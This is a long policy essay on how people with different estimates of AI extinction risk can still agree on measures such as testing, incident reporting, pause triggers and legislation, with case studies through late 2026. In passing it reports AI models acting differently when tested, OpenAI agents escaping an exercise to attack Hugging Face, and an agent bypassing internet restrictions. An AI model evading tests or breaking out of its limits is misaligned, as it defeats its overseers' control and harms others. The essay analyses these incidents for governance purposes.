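In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) try to reconcile researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, with those who worry about much more advanced AI. They propose working from particular policy measures, and recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups might want to restrict AI that secretly manipulates people, the first because it threatens privacy now and the second because they fear that one generation could use such tools to impose its values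 on all later ones.

Their best historical example is a group of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. They largely agreed on concrete policy goals and built links to officials and Soviet scientists, which helped prepare for the 1972 treaty. The example is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because the group had one fairly definite aim, while people who want to avoid extinction by AI have several incompatible ones.

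Stix and Maas list several drawbacks. Since the parties haven't discussed their deeper differences, they may not know when their agreement will break down. Agreeing early on one policy could also end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, they might agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers "should ensure responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without producing any action. The *Statement on AI Risk* has this problem. Stix and Maas propose tying the agreement to something specific, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

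### Four measures for three people

The table applies this advice to A, B and C, assuming their limits come from the break-even formula. If success is worth 100, abstaining is then worth 99 to A and B and 70 to C.

| Measure | Main cost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Staff time, embarrassment, some trade secrets | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Independent testing | Delay | Accepts a short delay | Accepts if the test is accurate enough | Accepts a long delay |
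| Building the means to pause | Public money and possible misuse | Accepts if misuse is unlikely | Accepts | Accepts |
| Immediate moratorium | Benefits of AI | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |

Incident reporting is the easiest to accept because it doesn't stop anyone from building anything. A expects the reports to be reassuring, B expects them to be alarming, and C wants to know if the risk is getting close to 30%.

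People with very different forecasts have reached a similar agreement in practice. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, wrote a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. All five support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that developers should have to disclose their safety measures and that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised not to find any.

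The agreement on survival may explain little of the support for transparency. The statement recommends transparency because it would be useful in many possible futures, including ones where AI never becomes very powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor could support all of it for reasons unrelated to extinction, just as the neighbour could support the speed limit to protect her house price. The shared goal still makes such measures harder to refuse, because a company that says it wants to prevent extinction owes people an explanation if it won't report that its AI escaped from a test.

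### Wanting the same test for different reasons

Information is worth having if some result would change what a person does. Suppose a test catches 95% of deadly systems and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Each person can use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of the probability that a system is deadly after seeing its test result.

| Person | Risk before the test | Risk after a pass | Risk after an alarm | Highest acceptable risk |
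|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.9% | 1% |
| B | 10% | 0.6% | 68% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 0.6% | 68% | 30% |

Before the test, B wants to stop and the other two want to go ahead. After the test, all three would launch the system if it passed and stop if the test raised an alarm. They can therefore vote for the same rule today without changing their minds about the risk or how much of it is acceptable.

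A and C value the test very differently. C values an immediate launch at 90. With the test, C has an 85.5% chance of a safe launch, worth 100, a 14% chance of an alarm that leads C to abstain, worth 70, and a 0.5% chance that the test misses a deadly system, worth 0. The expected value is 95.3, so the test is worth 5.3 to C. By the same calculation, it is worth only 0.04 to A.

If these values accrue evenly over 50 years, C would wait about ten years for the test and A would wait a little over two. B, who would never launch without the test, would wait as long as it took. C tolerates the most risk but has a much stronger reason than A to find out whether the system is deadly.

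Small changes in the test's accuracy can end the agreement. If the test caught 90% of deadly systems instead of 95%, B would still put the risk at 1.2% and refuse to launch even after a pass. If it caught 95% but raised a false alarm for 10% of safe systems, A would put the risk at 0.94% after an alarm and launch anyway. An agreement on "independent testing" that doesn't specify the test may be no more useful than an agreement on survival.

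People may also support a test because each side expects the result to favor their view, though they can't both be right about what will happen. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that when two people start with different beliefs, under certain conditions each expects a more informative test to bring the other's estimate closer to their own starting belief. In the example, A thinks an alarm is unlikely and expects B's estimate to fall from 10% to 4% on average. B thinks an alarm is more likely and expects A's estimate to rise from 0.1% to 0.27% on average.

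The result assumes that they agree on how the test works, but with AI people often don't. Nobody can measure how many deadly superintelligences a test would catch, because there are none to try it on. AI models have sometimes behaved differently when they knew they were being tested, as NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* notes, so a pass might mean little. A developer also has to build a system before anyone can test it, and in summer 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an exercise and attacked Hugging Face, as Common Dreams recounts. B might fairly count the danger of the test as part of the 1%.

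Geoffrey Hinton compares AI to medicines and would require companies to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before releasing it (Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it*). He also says that regulation isn't meant to stop people from developing things (Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide*). But B and C can still disagree about whether a system does more good than harm. A system with a 10% risk of extinction does on C's valuation, where launching is worth 90 and abstaining 70, but not on B's, where abstaining is worth 99. The authority would have to decide whose valuation to use before it could judge the evidence.

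### Being able to stop

A warning from the test is useless if nobody can act on it. If an order to stop would work only half the time, the test would be worth half as much to A and C. To enforce a pause, a government needs to know which companies are training powerful systems, have the legal power to stop them, and employ people who can tell whether the companies have obeyed.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to build much of this capacity now while avoiding overregulation in the short term. Their measures include reporting requirements, government testing and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. These measures could support many responses besides a pause. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible and want governments to spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance of making the arrival of transformative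 AI go better would justify the money. They conclude that optimists and pessimists should agree on building the capacity even if the two groups would use it differently.

This is a good argument for someone who accepts the premise that AI could transform society within ten years and trusts the government. Money may not be A's main worry. Someone who fears centralized control of AI, as LeCun does, could object that officials might use a power to stop dangerous systems against their political opponents or to protect a favoured company. On A's figures, a perfect test and a completely reliable way to stop would together be worth only about 0.1, and a one-in-ten chance that officials would permanently block a safe system would roughly cancel that benefit. A can support the capacity to stop systems if it has strong safeguards, such as court review and a time limit on every order, but B may find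 that these make it too weak.

B also has a tactical reason to hesitate, because politicians might pass the less demanding measures and then feel that they had dealt with the problem. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning advanced AI development would be a bad idea, but they tell its supporters to back the less demanding measures while campaigning for a ban. That advice is sensible if those measures make a ban easier to enforce later, but less so if they leave the public unwilling to do more.

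### Why a moratorium divides them

Each person has to judge an immediate moratorium on their present estimate, because it would start before any test result is available. If it lasted indefinitely and prevented the risk, it would raise B's expected value from 90 to 99, but lower A's from 99.9 to 99 and C's from 90 to 70. All three want humanity to survive, but A and C would be worse off by their own estimates.

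Making the moratorium more efficient wouldn't help much, because A and C object to losing the benefits of AI. A shorter halt might work if it produced something they wanted. On the figures above, both would accept a two-year halt that delivered the accurate test, but without the test the halt would only delay a launch they already favour.

The joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors fits this pattern. It has eleven points, and none of them is a moratorium. Bills in Congress divide along similar lines, with one requiring transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports, and another an immediate pause in advanced AI development. (Both appear in the Common Dreams article.)

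### If this happens, we stop

People who can't agree to stop now might agree on a trigger, an observation that would oblige them to stop later. A would expect to give up little by making such a promise, because A thinks the test has only about a 5% chance of raising an alarm. B and C put that chance at 14%. B would get a commitment to stop if the alarm is raised, without having to persuade A that the danger is real.

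The agreement is hardest to keep when the test raises an alarm. A then has a strong reason to look for faults in the test, and can justify launching just by deciding that the false-alarm rate was really 10%. After a pass, B could justify not launching by deciding that the test catches only 90% of deadly systems. Both could do this honestly, because the evidence about the test may be unclear and each would be looking for mistakes that support the decision they prefer.

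Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model is powerful enough to need extra caution, but they have no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). One company could therefore release a model that another would have held back, and both could say they had followed their own rules. A company that sets its own threshold can also raise it when a model gets close.

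The parties could reduce these problems by choosing the judge in advance, agreeing on how accurate the test is, and making a halt automatic unless the judge lifts it. They could also choose a trigger that leaves little to interpretation. "An AI system copies itself to an outside computer without permission" is easier to check than "an AI system seeks power". But a narrow trigger misses more dangerous systems, since a system could become deadly without copying itself.

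The trigger should also be something that one side expects and the other doesn't. For Kapoor and Kokotajlo, scores on existing benchmarks would be a poor choice, because the joint statement says that AI may match or beat human experts on nearly all of them by 2027 or 2028, and Kapoor thinks this could happen without AI replacing many workers. Failure at simple tasks would be no better, because none of the authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They are now working on measurements that would show which of their two futures is coming. This may be difficult, because the *AI 2027* side called the disagreement "paradigmatic" in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects self-improving AI to overtake any list of things AI can't do.

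### Hinton's case for common interests

Hinton thinks the shared interest in survival can achieve more than the sceptic allows, at least between governments. In Shanghai in July 2025, he said that no country wants AI to dominate humanity. He thought countries were unlikely to cooperate on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or fake videos, because they use these against each other, but that they could set up a network of institutions to work out how to build a highly intelligent AI "that doesn't want to get rid of people". He compared this to Soviet and American cooperation on nuclear non-proliferation (News Sniffer's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*). He has since suggested giving AI something like a mother's instincts towards her baby. GZERO Media (2025) adds that if American or Chinese scientists found out how to do this, it might lead to real international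 cooperation.

The arithmetic of the two-country race partly supports him. Suppose leading is worth 1, lagging 0.5 and extinction 0, and each country has an even chance of finishing first. One country has a safety method that keeps its risk at 10%, while its rival's risk is 20%. If it keeps the method secret, its expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.65. If it shares the method, the rival's risk also falls to 10% and its own expected value rises to 0.675. Sharing helps even a selfish country, because its own people would die too if its rival lost control of its AI.

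A pause differs from sharing a safety method because it can change which country leads, though sharing can sometimes do that too. If the method also made the rival's AI more useful and raised the rival's chance of finishing first above about 56%, the country that had the method would do better to keep it secret. Methods that make AI follow instructions more reliably could easily have this effect, since armies and businesses also want reliable AI. Hinton's argument therefore works best for methods that prevent a takeover without making AI much more powerful, and for narrow promises such as the one Washington and Beijing made in 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

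Each government also has to believe that a takeover could happen, and Trump may not. In a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin doubts that countries will hold back AI for long, because they would follow their own interests, want the technology's benefits and struggle to verify each other's restraint. He would settle for some transparency and accountability from whoever is at the frontier. A, B and C could all accept that, but B would still think the system shouldn't be built.

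## What the agreement has produced since 2023

A, B and C could all promise to stop when the risk becomes "intolerable", because each would take the word to mean a different level of risk. AI companies made a promise of this kind in May 2024, a year after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Since then, companies and legislators have written a great deal about catastrophic risk from AI, but very little about how much of that risk is acceptable.

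### The promise made in Seoul

In the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to explain how it had chosen its thresholds. They also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a system at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

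The document gives no figure for the probability or severity of the harm. Each company could define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards around the model or other factors. It could also change its approach later, as long as it gave its reasons in public. B and C, whose limits are 1% and 30%, could both keep this promise and still make opposite decisions about the same system.

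At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. None of the company policies or laws described below contains a shared limit on probability.

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest part to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, reports that four more companies had joined by December 2025 and that twelve had published policies. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen companies. The other six original companies (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) were not on METR's list ten months after the summit in France.

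The existing policies are not all a result of the Seoul summit. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic had a policy that September, eight months before the summit. The Seoul commitments probably helped spread the practice, but nobody can tell which of the later companies would have written a policy anyway.

### Thresholds without probabilities

Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic's policy at the time referred to reducing risk to "acceptable levels". Neither phrase specifies a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. Microsoft, in a policy METR quotes, defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding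 of the risks is still developing.

Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to set a limit on probability first and then work out which capabilities would breach it, but companies have mostly published the capabilities without the limit. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that Anthropic had not explained how it defined certain thresholds, and that the company called itself "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic shared its list of worrying weapons-related capabilities only with selected organisations.

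In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people a year try to start an epidemic with a model's help, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of an epidemic is about 10%, and a safeguard that stops 99% of the attempts lowers it to about 0.1%. With no agreed limit on the risk, a company that would accept 1% releases the model and a company that would accept 0.01% doesn't, though both have promised to minimise the risk sufficiently.

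In ordinary risk management, an organisation decides what counts as acceptable at the planning stage, before it analyses the risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that safety practices for the most advanced AI often fit badly with established methods and may even undermine them. Which risks to accept is one of the problems they examine.

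xAI's policy shows that a numerical limit doesn't solve everything. The company set a limit of about 50% on how often a model could lie in a test called MASK. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI still released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The newsletter fairly objects that losing control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on their own. The limit was precise, but xAI decided which models it covered. The limit also applied only to lying in a test, and nobody knows how to convert that into a probability of catastrophe.

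### Measuring risk against rivals

Companies also differ over what to compare a model with. OpenAI's biology threshold is based on how much the model helps someone who already has the tools available in 2021, which is a fixed baseline. But GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicate in their frameworks that they also consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk from competitors' models. That baseline rises whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

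Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows a new model to add 0.2 percentage points to the current yearly risk of a disaster. The first release raises the risk from zero to 0.2%, and the second raises it to 0.4%. After ten releases the risk is 2%, and neither company has broken its rule. If both had measured from the original baseline, the second release would already have been over the limit.

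The best defence of the moving baseline is that withholding a model protects hardly anyone if criminals can get the same help from a competitor. This is a good argument about misuse but a much weaker one about loss of control, because a second system that might escape adds to the danger even if the first is just as likely to escape.

### Weaker promises to pause

A pledge to pause is more demanding than a pledge to test, since pausing could make a company fall behind its competitors. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes three such promises in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards did not keep up with them. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and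 OpenAI said it would "halt further development" in similar circumstances.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change follows the reasoning that Coxon attributed to his former colleagues, who doubted that others would act responsibly if they themselves stopped. A lone pause might achieve little, but if every company waits until it has a comfortable lead, nobody will pause when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

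The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) claims that the retreat was general, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. These four are a minority of the nine companies in the index and half of the eight where METR had found a condition for halting development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they also received the highest grades. So it is true that most leading companies loosened their limits only if "leading" means the top few rather than everyone in the index.

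The ranking is less strange than it looks, because a company that never promised to pause has no promise to weaken. The institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, uses the same phrase for pledges that companies abandoned and pledges that they qualified. Still, some of the new conditions explicitly mention competitors, which is very direct evidence of competitive pressure.

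OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September, after another agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models, with no fixed end (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI gave up time in both cases, but each pause followed a particular failure that it had to fix, so the pauses are better evidence for the effect of incidents than for the effect of signing statements.

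### Laws that count the victims

Legislators have been more willing than companies to quantify the harm. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition doesn't specify how likely such an incident may be. Britain's criterion for major industrial sites has a similar threshold of 50 deaths, but it also specifies a frequency.

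SB 53 lets large developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In the passage that METR reproduces, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify those capabilities. A company can therefore comply by setting a lax threshold and sticking to it.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 barred a developer from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or at least $1 billion of damage. This version also quantified the harm but not the probability that would make the risk unreasonable. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's, with more emphasis on disclosure.

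The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets no numerical limit in its main rule on acceptable risk. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, and can add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached, but the company decides where to set it. The code is stricter about methods for assessing risk, which will often have to be at least state of the art unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with something simpler. Better methods help companies estimate a risk, but don't determine whether it is acceptable.

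Model Republic argues that Anthropic's rewrite exposed a gap in these laws. SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, makes a company keep to its own framework but does little to stop the company from replacing that framework with a weaker one. The company must at least publish and justify the change.

Federal proposals from 2026 repeat the pattern. The table sets them beside the texts already in force.

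| Text | How it describes the harm | How it describes the probability | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | "Severe" | "Intolerable" | Each company |
| EU code of practice | Tiers, mostly based on capabilities | No figure | Each company, under EU supervision |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Each company, by its own framework |
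| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | "Catastrophic" | "Imminent" | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable", near-term | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI above a level of capability | None | A new federal agency |

Vague words about probability are normal in law, and they can be useful. Courts decide what is reasonable for drivers and surgeons without a percentage, and officials can't enforce a 1% limit if nobody can measure the risk. But courts can draw on many past car accidents. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents AI companies had disclosed so far involved no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. The first judge to decide whether a model poses a "foreseeable" risk of that size will have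 no such case to go by, and could be someone like A or someone like B.

### September 2026

Three events heightened tensions over AI in the late summer of 2026. Investigators described how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had reached the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages during the July attack. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the attack, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. OpenAI released a more powerful model, Astra, on 3 September, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later.

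Amodei then published his essay calling for slower development. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating with other countries. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators regardless of what others did. Altman agreed about the pace and said OpenAI would match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Companies accepted outside evaluators at once, but the slowdown, which would have required a much bigger sacrifice, remained a proposal.

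At the end of the month, Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the heads of Google and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that the accord is voluntary and relies on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, though it leaves room for regulation later. Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Auditors can tell a company that its model is riskier than the last one, but they would need a limit on acceptable risk to know whether to object.

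Washington announced that the United States and China, the two governments with the most at stake, had agreed to a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel doesn't require either country to slow its AI development, but it could be useful in a crisis, since each side might otherwise mistake an escaped AI for an attack.

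A coalition of campaign groups thought voluntary measures were plainly insufficient. In a letter to the Senate's leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 16 September, the coalition asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. The signatories ranged from the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund to Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They presumably don't share a P(doom), but they didn't need to agree on one to sign the letter. They called the risks "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential" and left the acceptable level of risk to whoever writes the standards.

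### From momentum to standstill

Senators were already preparing a bipartisan bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it as early as the following week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft would have put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The duty was to take "reasonable" steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were doing so, under the plan described in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

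The agreement began to break down within a day of the hopeful report, when Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute about how far the bill should go. By the 16th, the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). On the 29th, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who were working together on the bill, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said he was "frustrated". Meanwhile, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

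Different attitudes to risk explain only part of the collapse. The election was close, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump opposed regulation, and the dispute over whether to override state laws is partly about federalism. But the senators all seem to have agreed that catastrophe was worth preventing, and that wasn't enough to get a bill introduced.

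Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to do so. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency wrote safety rules. A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person up to 20 years in prison.

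This is the only proposal in the table that accepts a large and obvious sacrifice. It avoids the question of probability by basing the ban on capability, but its definition is hard to apply. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A strict regulator might say that some existing models already meet it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes other criteria in the bill, including the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. If meeting any one criterion is enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face may qualify.

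A permanent ban also goes further than the October 2025 statement, which would end its prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied. Under the break-even formula, someone who wants the ban no matter how small the risk becomes must think that building AI successfully would be no better than not building it. Sanders can reject the formula, and his stated reason is partly that he objects to letting a few technology billionaires decide everyone's future.

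### Where the bills stood in December

The FRONTIER Act, a more moderate House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use matters, since OpenAI's agents did their damage before they were released. "Imminent" may be a poor fit for superintelligence, because a system that will probably kill everyone in five years isn't obviously an imminent risk.

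Anthropic's draft bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress, gives the government less power. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before anyone could halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. The bill would cover only the largest developers and override some state laws, according to Baker Botts. A company that expects to be the defendant has an interest in all of these provisions except the one that covers it. The provisions could also be sensible protection against the political misuse that worries people like A, and readers can't tell from the text alone which motive was stronger.

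None of these bills had become law by early December. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and possibly a December floor vote on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Instead, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only the weaker state laws and would add audits of recursive self-improvement. Sanders and Casar had introduced their ban in both houses, according to Crowell & Moring. In the Senate talks, Cruz was looking to the next Congress, which he hoped would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

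Democrats won both houses in November and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If Trump vetoed a safety bill, an override would need every Democrat plus as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. WPXI reports that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on the core of a bill, though mandatory incident reports, independent evaluation and a "kill switch" were among the leading ideas. A, B and C could all accept most of those measures.

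### Telling the causes apart

The July attack didn't cause the Seoul commitments, the company policies, SB 53 or the weakening of the pause pledges, because all of them came earlier. It didn't start the push for federal legislation either. Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft on 4 June, and Anthropic published the framework behind its own bill the same month. Sanders had proposed a pause on AI development on 25 March, in a bill about data centers that he presented as a way "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

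The attack probably made the later demands stronger. Between March and September, Sanders moved from a pause to a permanent ban with prison sentences, and his announcement quotes the agents' messages at length. The coalition wrote in its letter that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers "demand a strong response". But people don't always name the reasons that moved them, and an advocate who already wanted regulation would cite the most alarming recent event. The attack, Astra's release, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay also came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

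OpenAI's pauses are the clearest evidence that incidents lead companies to pause work, because the company stopped particular work after particular failures. Shared concern may still have mattered, since a company whose leaders had never admitted that AI could be catastrophic might have fixed the bug and carried on. This is hard to check without an otherwise similar company to compare with OpenAI.

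In one exit poll from the election, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers. But because the poll combined AI with data centers, someone angry about an electricity bill could give the same answer as someone afraid of extinction. Similarly, some of the 64% who said in September's AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast may have been worried about jobs, children or deepfakes. Both polls give politicians a reason to regulate AI without showing that voters have a view on how much extinction risk to accept.

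Competition gave companies a reason to make their pause pledges conditional and gave Trump a reason to resist regulation. But it also led to the AI measure with the best prospects in Congress at the start of December, a set of tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. The leaders of both parties in the House wanted to add it to the annual defence bill. A spying scandal involving Nvidia had helped advance the measure. Until then, commercial interests had favoured sales, and by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped (Lau and colleagues). Someone who fears extinction could support the limits because they might slow one side of the race, but so could someone who puts the risk at zero and only wants to beat China.
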